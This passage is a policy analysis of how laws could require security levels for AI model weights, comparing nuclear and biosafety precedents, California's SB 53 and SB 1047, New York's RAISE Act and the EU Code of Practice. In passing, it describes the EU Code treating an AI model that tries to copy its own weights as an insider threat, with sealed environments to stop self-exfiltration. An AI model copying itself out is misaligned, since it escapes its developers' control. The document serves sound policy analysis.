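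### Nuclear categories and biosafety levels

The framework is meant to treat AI the way the United States already treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Its scale is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The Energy Department puts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories 1 to 3 according to the worst likely result of an uncontrolled release. An accident could cause serious harm beyond the site in category 1, only within the site in category 2, and only close to the source in category 3. For most facilities, analysts compare the amount of each radioactive material in the building with published threshold quantities. The operator must then write a safety analysis, whose depth depends on the hazard, and that analysis determines the particular safeguards. Saying that each category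 has its own required safeguards makes the system sound more automatic than it is.

Biosafety levels come closer to a fixed list. Each of the four levels is a set of working practices, equipment and building features. Level 1 is for microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for germs such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can spread through the air and kill, and requires features such as controlled airflow and two sets of self-closing doors. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. Each level builds on the one below, as RAND's security levels do. A laboratory chooses the level after assessing both the germ and the planned work. The CDC's biosafety manual is advisory, but grant conditions and the rules on the most dangerous pathogens make much of it compulsory in practice.

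Both schemes mainly protect people from accidents, whereas a rule on weights must protect against theft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on material that could go into a bomb are a closer match. They sort the material by type, enrichment and quantity. The top category starts at five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or two kilograms of plutonium. A site that holds this much must be able to defeat an attacking force that the commission specifies in advance. The category of material therefore determines which attacker the site must stop, much as a cyber finding would lead to SL4 under an AI tier. Supporters of AI tiers would have a stronger precedent if they cited these rules.

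The analogy with plutonium and pathogens is weakest on stability. An inspector can weigh a stock of plutonium, and it will weigh the same next year. Most pathogens keep their class for years. A model's abilities can change within weeks, through further training, better software tools around it or a user finding a better way to ask. When biologists alter a virus in a way that might make it spread more easily, the laboratory has to reassess the risk before the work continues. A model in development is more like that altered virus, so a law modelled on biosafety would need a new assessment after each significant change. Gottheimer's bill would partly do this by having the NSA repeat its review after substantial modifications.

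The law would also need a way to lower a model's tier once other companies have published the weights of equally capable models. Nuclear rules offer no guidance on this, because plutonium stays dangerous however many people have it. Biosafety offers a little, because assessors consider whether a vaccine or treatment exists. An AI agency could similarly lower a model's tier once good defences against the capability were in wide use.

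### A worked example

Suppose a statute has three tiers for cyber ability, with thresholds similar to those in OpenAI's policy.

| Tier | Finding about the model | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosses neither cyber threshold | SL2 |
| 2 | Breaks into reasonably well-defended systems without human help | SL3 |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | SL4 |

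SL2 applies from the first day of training. The developer must have its model tested every three months during training and again after any major change. When a model enters a higher tier, the developer must immediately stop training and using it, and keep the weights on an isolated network until examiners confirm that the new security level is in place. The dates and scores that follow are invented, and the waiting times come from RAND's estimate for SL3.

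A company starts training a model on 1 March. On 1 June testers give a checkpoint 20 attempts at breaking into a copy of an ordinary company network, with the tools a hacker would use. The statute sets the pass mark at 10, and the model succeeds 14 times. Against hardened systems with no publicly known flaws, it succeeds once in 20 attempts, below the same pass mark. On 15 June the agency places the model in tier 2, so its weights need SL3.

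How soon the company can resume training depends on what it did a year earlier. If it read the table when it was planning the model and began work on SL3 the previous June, it will finish in time even if the work takes 12 months, RAND's longest estimate. Examiners confirm the level and training resumes within days. A rival that gets the same result on the same date, but has only SL2 in place, would wait until at least mid-December and perhaps until the following June. Under the companies' own policies, the rival might have gained a lead by delaying spending on security. Under the legal requirement, that decision would hold up its training for six to 12 months, which is the most concrete form of the argument that the law should not reward weak security.

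The same cost gives both companies a strong reason to hope for a low score, and perhaps to test the model less thoroughly than they could. The framework would guard against this with examiners inside the company.

By September the first company has trained its model further and connected it to better software for searching code. Testers repeat the exercise, and the model now succeeds against 12 of the 20 hardened systems. This moves it to tier 3, so its weights need SL4. The company must stop again and move every copy, including any that a cloud provider holds, to the isolated network. A company that had prepared only for SL3 would still have to install SL4's hardware controls and would have little idea when it could resume. Notice would have helped it in June because it had guessed the next tier correctly, but in September its guess would have been one tier too low.

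The statute would also prevent the company from publishing the weights of models in either of the upper tiers, since a file offered for download can't be kept at SL3. Supporters would regard this as the purpose of the rule. But researchers and smaller companies that build on published models would be unable to build on these, and a legislature that enacted the table would have restricted open publication, perhaps without a separate vote on it.

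## The case for letting developers set their own levels

Under the hypothetical statute, a company had to stop training twice in one year, the second time because it had prepared for the wrong tier. Opponents of legal tiers would let developers choose their own security levels. The law might still require each company to publish and follow a plan for protecting its weights, but the company would decide what the plan contains.

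### What the developer knows

A developer knows where every copy of its weights is stored, who needs access to them and which parts of its network it can redesign. Companies with equally capable models may need quite different defences. A company that trains models in its own building can control the doors and disconnect the machines from the internet. One that rents machines relies on the cloud provider's guards and employees, so more of its protection has to come from encryption and its contract with the provider. A legal list of required measures designed for the first company would make the second pay for measures that hardly help it.

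Fixed rules also become outdated. RAND expected this of its own lists, and Anthropic's policy went through four versions in about three months. John Bailey defends the American state laws on this basis in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A lobbying paper on the EU's draft rules, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, applied the argument to weights. It warned that detailed instructions for storing them would lock in practices that are still changing, and asked for measures that state the desired outcome instead.

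The argument that rules go out of date is stronger against lists of controls than against security levels. A duty to stop ten professional hackers with a million-dollar budget stays the same when a better encryption chip appears, although the equipment needed to meet it changes. The pairing of a capability with a level can also go out of date, for instance when someone publishes a model that makes the capability common, but probably more slowly than a list of controls does.

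Legislators also have little evidence about which rules work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which examined California's bill, cited the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared. If each company publishes its own plan, regulators can study several designs in use before they pick one. However, they may learn less about weight security than about other dangers, because a developer may never notice that its security failed.

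Publication is also supposed to improve the plans. SaferAI could score the companies' frameworks only because they were public, and each company can see from the scores which rivals promise more. A legal duty to publish extends this pressure to companies that would rather not take part. SaferAI's low scores suggest the pressure has had a modest effect so far, though the companies wrote most of those frameworks voluntarily.

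Intelligence agencies know far more than any company about what foreign spies can do. A company choosing a security level for a model with strong hacking ability would know its own servers well but would have to guess at much of the threat.

### Plans, codes and accords

Governments have used three methods that mostly leave the choice of level to the developer. They differ in what happens to a company that falls short.

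| Method | Example | Who chooses the level | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published plan that binds its author | California's SB 53 | The developer | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| A code that counts towards compliance with a law | The EU's Code of Practice | The developer, above a minimum class of attacker | No penalty under the code itself, but regulators may find a breach of the AI Act |
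| A voluntary accord | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | The developer | Criticism |

The Seoul commitments are the weakest of these. At a summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and to invest in protecting unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. No court can enforce the promise, and it left each company free to decide how much protection was enough. It still had an effect, since several of the frameworks that SaferAI later scored came out after the summit.

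### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California SB 53* (2025) requires each of these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The framework must include how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

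The clause specifies no security level, class of attacker or control. Elsewhere, the law requires the developer to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them. The duty on weights is separate from these provisions, so a developer could satisfy the clause by describing one standard of weight security for all its models, however dangerous the newest one is.

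The law also leaves "unreleased" undefined. The word presumably covers a model that customers use through the developer's servers while the weights stay private. But a company could argue that offering the model to customers releases it, so the clause would cover only models still in development. That reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose, but a court has to base its decision on the law's wording.

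SB 53 counts a danger as a catastrophic risk if the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through listed events such as expert help with a weapon. Because the definition includes storage, a developer that assesses its catastrophic risks has reason to consider what a thief might do with poorly secured model weights.

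The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and said developers need only set out "whether and how" they manage these risks. To answer opponents' objections, legislators dropped the independent audits that earlier versions would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, which would require its competitors to do what it already did.

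Suppose a developer promises in its framework to protect against organised criminals, but its defences would stop only a lone hacker. It has failed to comply with its own framework, and only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. If the developer had promised only to stop the lone hacker, it would have broken no rule. It could also lower its promise at any time by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days, although this would presumably not excuse the earlier breach.

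Outsiders may have trouble comparing companies' promises about securing model weights. SB 53 allows a developer to redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. These redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief, but they make the strength of companies' security harder to compare than their capability thresholds.

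The public also might not learn of a theft. A developer must report stolen weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The harm from a stolen model may come years later and in another country, and investigators may never connect it to the theft. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied the weights and hurt nobody, the developer would have no duty under this clause to tell the state. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes damage to property, but they cover only employees whose jobs involve these risks.

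Developers also have a reason to promise less when their plans are binding. OpenAI promises less in the document it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 than in its voluntary framework. It may have had other reasons, but a careful lawyer would advise any company to put its ambitious promises in the document that the state cannot enforce. SB 53 limits this tactic a little by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

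### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter and moved towards California's approach. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols.

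MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with California's but kept several original provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and repeat violations carry up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A repeat offender risks a larger fine in New York than in California.

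The version that the legislature first passed would have required "reasonable" safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, as ARI described it at the time, and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" doesn't specify a security level either, but it would have let a court consider whether protection against a lone hacker was good enough for a model that could help make a pathogen. Under a law that measures a company against its own protocol, a court can consider only whether the company followed that protocol.

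Illinois has added SB 315, which also requires audits. Bailey groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) finds the Act similarly vague about how these developers should assess and reduce risk, and says the Code of Practice is meant to supply the detail. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and published the final text on 10 July 2025.

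Measure 4.1 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires each developer that signs to define its own tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present abilities. Every signatory must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each tier, the signatory's framework must outline the safety and security measures that a model reaching it would need.

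The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation or failed defences. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the protection, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risk again. This process resembles a table of legal tiers, except that the company writes the thresholds and judges the results.

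The Code leaves companies less freedom on security, which Commitment 6 covers. Measure 6.1 requires developers to specify, in a "Security Goal", which attackers they intend to stop, given their models' current and expected capabilities. These must include at least insiders and non-state external threats. The glossary describes a non-state external threat as an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This nearly matches RAND's OC3, so a developer that meets the goal has roughly SL3 protection against outsiders.

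This minimum appears higher than what some signatories' own policies require. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that help with biological weapons, but SL2 would not reliably stop ten professionals. Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, while the Code's definition of an insider includes senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who have been hired, and an AI model that tries to copy its own weights. Both companies signed the Code in 2025, and their actual security may already be better than their policies require.

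Under Measure 6.2, signatories must apply the protections listed in an appendix or use alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only into memory that is erased when the power goes off. They must check at least every six months which people and programs may use the weights. Staff with access need background checks, and models must run in sealed environments so that they cannot copy themselves out.

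The Code's list has fewer numbers than RAND's. It calls for limits on how many people have unrestricted access and suggests limits on the rate of outgoing data, but it sets no figure for either, while RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 50 people unrestricted access. The Code also includes confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, but only "as appropriate". Developers need regular reviews by outside security experts only if their own expertise is inadequate. As with OpenAI's list for High models, an inspector could confirm that every item was in place without knowing whether the whole system would defeat ten professionals.

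Measure 6.2 also lets developers phase in the protections as a model's capabilities grow. They don't have to pay to guard an early, harmless checkpoint as tightly as the finished model. The Code doesn't tie the stages to particular capabilities, so developers choose when each protection starts.

### Models weaker than a published one

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. When a company such as Moonshot publishes the weights of a stronger model, the security duty for weaker closed models ends without a decision by any regulator.

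The Code does not specify whether a closed model must be inferior to a published one in every capability or only overall to qualify for the exemption. A closed model might be worse at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. The Code's test for whether a new model is as safe as an older one covers both general ability and ability in the dangerous field. The same test would suit the exemption, since a terrorist would want the pathogen skills and care little about the rest. A closed model that only equals the published one is still subject to the duty.

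The security duty also ends once the developer itself publishes a model's weights. The Code therefore allows open publication, which the invented statute would forbid, but a signatory must first decide that the remaining risks are acceptable.

### The March 2025 draft and SL3

The final text dropped a reference to RAND that had appeared four months earlier in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and the other chairs. The draft's security commitment required protection that would meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and gave SL4 and SL5 as examples of the higher goals that signatories would also have to pursue. The detailed measures were to specify how. SL3 would have been an explicit minimum for developers of the most advanced models in Europe that signed the Code.

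The experts removed the security level's name but kept its description of the attacker. The attacker in the final glossary closely matches OC3, so developers would start from a similar minimum under either version. However, the final commitment has no equivalent of the draft's progression to SL4 and SL5. The Security Goal need only cover "other expected threat actors" in light of the model's capabilities. The draft also protected training code, training data and algorithmic insights, whereas the protections listed in the final version concentrate on the weights.

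The chairs did not explain the change in their statement on the final text. The European Commission had announced that the last round of drafting would respond to stakeholders' comments, and the lobbying paper had already asked for less prescriptive rules on weights. But that paper concerned the second draft, and naming SL3 is not especially prescriptive, because RAND defines the level by what the security must achieve. The experts may have preferred a definition within the text to one in an American research report that RAND can revise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for developers that requires "at least" RAND's SL3, apparently to fit the third draft, which is some evidence that companies could have worked with the name.

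### The Code's legal force

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in July 2025. According to its objectives, the Code is a guide to demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations under the Act. The objectives are reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the full text by one of the Code's vice-chairs.

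In a dispute with the regulator, a signatory to the Code can still point to its Security Goal and its register of weights as evidence that its cybersecurity is adequate. A developer that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duty. If a signatory ignores its Security Goal, the Commission cannot fine it for breaking the Code, but it can treat the failure as evidence that the company breached the Act. The Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that ceiling is more than 15 times California's maximum for a single violation.

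The third draft described the Code as a possible stopgap until the EU adopts a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that supports a European law. Such a standard could bring back a named security level. Until then, the minimum has legal weight mainly because companies chose to sign the Code, and a developer that dislikes the minimum can argue that less security is adequate.

### Verification and minimum standards

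In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI, an advocacy group that later asked Congress for binding safety standards, supports California's law as a good first step for one state but opposes copying it for the whole country. It objects that SB 53 includes no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so the Attorney General must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. This is a serious weakness for weight security because companies may redact the details of their defences.

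The group also points out that the law sets no minimum for the commitments. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and a company that regrets a promise can publish a new policy without it. The Assembly committee's description supports this reading, since a law that requires developers to state "whether and how" they manage a risk lets them state that they do not manage it. ARI quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

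Bailey replies that disclosure is a starting point, and that the state laws already hold developers to their safety commitments. Before SB 53, a company could break its published policy and face only criticism. Now it risks a lawsuit, and employees who report the breach have legal protection. Defenders can add that legislators could require audits without choosing a security level, as Illinois's audit duty suggests. An auditor can check a company against its own plan as readily as against a statute.

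That answers the complaint about verification better than the complaint about standards. If a company fully carried out a plan for SL2, an auditor would have to approve its security, even if the model could help a terrorist group make a pathogen. Defenders of this approach would have to rely on reputation, customers or the fear of later regulation to make the company aim higher. The EU's experts let companies write the capability tiers but set a minimum by specifying the least capable outside attacker that every signatory must plan to stop.

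ARI proposes a compromise. Federal agencies would set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best practices that emerge from companies' published commitments. ARI accepts that fixed rules become outdated and warns that Congress can take years to amend a law, even when everyone agrees on the change, so it wants agencies to be able to update the requirements themselves. ARI also quotes the California report on AI policy that SB 53 was meant to put into effect. The report compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which misled the public despite the evidence, and calls independent verification necessary. The audits that California's legislators removed would have been a step towards that.

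## The case for one minimum security level set without capability tests

California can hold a developer to its published plan, but a developer whose plan promises little can comply with weak protection. Security tiers set by law would prevent this, but each requirement would then depend on a test result. A third approach would legally require every large developer to reach one security level, perhaps SL3, before training its next major model, regardless of that model's capabilities.

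### What a developer knows before training

A developer can estimate its computation and spending before training, so it knows by then whether a rule based on either applies to it and can protect every checkpoint, including the first. The invented three-tier statute required only SL2 from March until the agency's decision in mid-June, so a criminal syndicate could have stolen the weights during those months. With SL3 as a fixed minimum, the June test would not have changed the security requirement, and neither company would have had to stop training.

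Computation and spending are also harder to dispute than capability. An inspector with access to a company's records can count the chips it used and the hours they ran, and accountants already check what companies spend. But two competent testers can give the same model different tools and reach different conclusions about what it can do.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that developers have reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them brings new legal duties. The public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities, so such a law could leave everyone less informed. Under a fixed minimum, a high score on a pathogen test doesn't raise the developer's security requirements, so those requirements give it no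 reason to limit testing.

A security level also describes a company at least as much as a model. Staff screening, network design and supplier checks protect every model a developer holds, and a failure in one place can expose the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that vets its employees badly and lets a saboteur into its internal systems. A rule that applied only to particular models could miss that failure, as well as the theft of a training method.

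### Triggers based on computation

The EU and three American states use training computation to decide which developers have special duties. Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings, reported in July 2026 that California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's 10^25. The EU's threshold is only a presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact (Article 51 of the AI Act, in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

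These figures determine which developers have duties, but not how well they must protect their weights. A fixed-minimum law could use the same trigger and add a required level, such as SL3 for any unreleased model above 10^26. The EU has come closest to this, because a developer that passes 10^25 and signs the Code of Practice must plan to stop ten professional hackers, roughly SL3 against outsiders, before anyone has tested its model.

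### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer itself. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and whose duties often depend on the firm's size. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, and a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. A bank's product or an AI model can become riskier in this way.

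They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. It would also exempt start-ups. In 2025 they counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and with so few firms involved the attempt would be obvious.

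The paper does not propose a security level. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants, and say they may disagree with each other about which to choose. A law with a fixed minimum would use their trigger but set the security level itself.

They also concede that a spending threshold could cover too few developers, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a firm that spends far less than $1 billion could hold weights that terrorists would want.

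### What SB 1047 would have required

In 2024, California came close to requiring security before training when its legislature passed SB 1047. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, at market prices for rented computers. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

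The bill would have required the developer to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before starting to train such a model. These would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Security specialists usually apply the term to state-backed groups, which RAND puts in OC4 or above.

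An opponent's essay, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called this reference the bill's "single biggest flaw", but it quotes a version of the clause without the word "reasonable". Because of that word, a court could have decided that no company can reasonably be expected to stop a top-priority state operation, which would have put the duty much closer to SL3 than to SL5.

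The clause therefore named a strong attacker without fixing a security level. It also depended on a judgment about capability, because protection had to suit the risks of a model that did not yet exist. A developer would have had to forecast those risks, and the Attorney General could have disputed the forecast only later. A law that simply required SL3 would have avoided this problem, but it could not have demanded more for a model that plainly needed it.

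SB 1047 went further than its successor, SB 53, in other ways. It would have required an independent audit every year from 2026. It would also have required developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, whereas SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has led to injury or death.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed, 10^26 operations.

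### How well computation tracks danger

Epoch AI, a non-profit that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, has found strong exceptions to the rule that more computation makes a better model. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes one of them to a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text from a huge collection, then post-train it on narrower tasks. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new post-training techniques for reasoning let them cut pre-training computation roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

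Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. These techniques let OpenAI make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search, probably with less computation. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for several models, most from mid-2025, with the two legal thresholds.

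| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | Probably below 10^25 | Below | Below |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Not known | Probably below |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Above | Uncertain |
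| xAI Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Suppose that in late 2024 a law had required SL3 for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and nothing for the rest. OpenAI would have had to protect GPT-4, by then more than a year old, against criminal syndicates. It could have kept o1-mini on an ordinary server, although Ball and Ramakrishnan report that this small model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A thief who wanted help with hacking would probably have preferred o1-mini, so the law would have required too much security for GPT-4 and too little for o1-mini.

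The state's threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed GPT-5 too. When OpenAI released the reasoning version of that model in August 2025, it treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, so its own policy required stronger security for weights that the state threshold would probably not have covered. Epoch AI also searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none that developers had disclosed, so a compute trigger at either figure would leave out the specialised models that Newsom had in mind.

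Computation remains a proxy for capability despite these exceptions, but a weaker one. Epoch AI still finds that computation and test performance rise together, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more computation than GPT-4.5. But Epoch's computation figures can't show how closely computation and performance are linked, because it inferred many of them from test scores.

That method is imprecise when used from outside. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose computation it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider could not say with confidence whether a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 had crossed 10^26. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold the details that would improve such estimates. An official would need to see the company's records to establish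 a figure that is hard to dispute.

Even that official would need a definition of total training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that one model uses to write training material for another, or a failed stretch of training that the developer repeats. A developer whose total was near the threshold would choose whichever answers kept it below.

### More models above the threshold

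A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run would be only a tenth of the largest run less than 18 months later.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 others. It put only Grok-3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In July 2026 Mondaq still counted only a handful above 10^26, but the true number may be much higher because many developers do not disclose their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models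 above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

A threshold that covers hundreds of models would impose SL3 on developers whose models are years behind the best. Regulators can raise the threshold but have been slow to do so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 2023 threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

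A spending trigger handles most of these cases better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing costs for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank. A $1 billion threshold would have covered OpenAI in both years, including o1-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It would still miss a small laboratory with a dangerous biology model.

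### A fixed minimum with tiers above it

A legislature could combine a fixed minimum with capability thresholds. Every developer above a spending threshold would have to keep its unreleased weights at SL3 from the first day of training, and a finding of greater danger would raise the requirement to SL4 or higher. The EU's third draft was similar, with SL3 for all signatories and higher goals for more capable models. RAND's 262 controls could serve as a starting point for the minimum.

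In the earlier example, the September test would still force a move to SL4. The rival with only SL2 would still face the consequences of its delay, because it would have to finish the security work before it started training instead of stopping halfway through.

Unlike tiers alone, a minimum of SL3 would give weights serious protection before any test results came in, and if a dangerous model mistakenly scored low, it would still be protected at SL3 instead of SL2. The minimum would also stop developers from choosing a weak standard for themselves, as California's law allows. Companies could still choose how to meet it, provided the law defined SL3 by the attackers it must stop instead of requiring every measure on RAND's list.

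The tiers would in turn fix the main fault of a single minimum, which is that it sets one level for very different models. SL3 is not designed to stop a state's intelligence agency, and requiring SL4 of every large developer would slow research on models that no agency wants. Tiers could also cover small developers if the law applied them to anyone whose model crossed a capability threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a trigger based on clearly dangerous abilities might be reasonable, but they would want legislators to draft it cautiously while experts still disagree about how to recognise such abilities.

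Testing would remain the weak point of the combined system. A developer already at SL3 would still gain from a score just below the threshold for SL4, where the extra security is most expensive, and a small laboratory might never test its model at all. Fewer decisions would depend on tests, but the hardest ones still would.

A company that spends billions on AI may hold hundreds of minor models, such as one that transcribes speech, and guarding them all at SL3 would waste money. The EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a published one would free most of them from the requirement. If the minimum also covered published models, no large developer could release any weights. Limiting it to unreleased weights would let legislators regulate publication through the capability tiers, according to the danger.

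## Can capability be measured well enough to assign a security level?

Assigning any security level above a fixed minimum requires someone to judge from test results what a model can do. If testers miss an ability the model has, the assigned level will be too low. If they give weight to an ability that would be of little use to a real criminal, it will be too high. Studies from 2025 and 2026 document both errors, and the results of one evaluation could have supported very different conclusions.

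### Abilities that testers miss

A test records what a model did with the instructions, tools and computing budget the testers gave it. Someone who steals the model can give it more, so the score is closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the model's capability. Lyptus Research, which studies how well AI models attack computer systems, tested GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model from February 2026, with different token budgets. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task a model can manage, counted in the hours a person would need. The time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

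Lyptus also found that time horizons in this field had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 hours to 10.5 takes about ten months, so a tester who limited tokens to save money would have underestimated the model by that much progress. At the 2024 running cost that RAND cited, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, ten million tokens cost under $50, so the tester would have saved very little.

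Suppose a statute required SL4 for any model with a cyber horizon above eight hours. Testers using the smaller budget would have placed GPT-5.3 Codex well below that threshold, and testers using the larger budget would have placed it above the threshold. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring testers to raise the budget until the score stops rising, although that could take many rounds.

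The same gap opens after testing, when someone connects the model to better software. Testers can't measure the effect of software that hasn't been written yet, so drafters can only allow for it with a safety margin, setting the trigger well below the point where they expect danger. Lyptus's result suggests the margin would have to be large, since a factor of three would not have covered even the effect of the bigger token budget.

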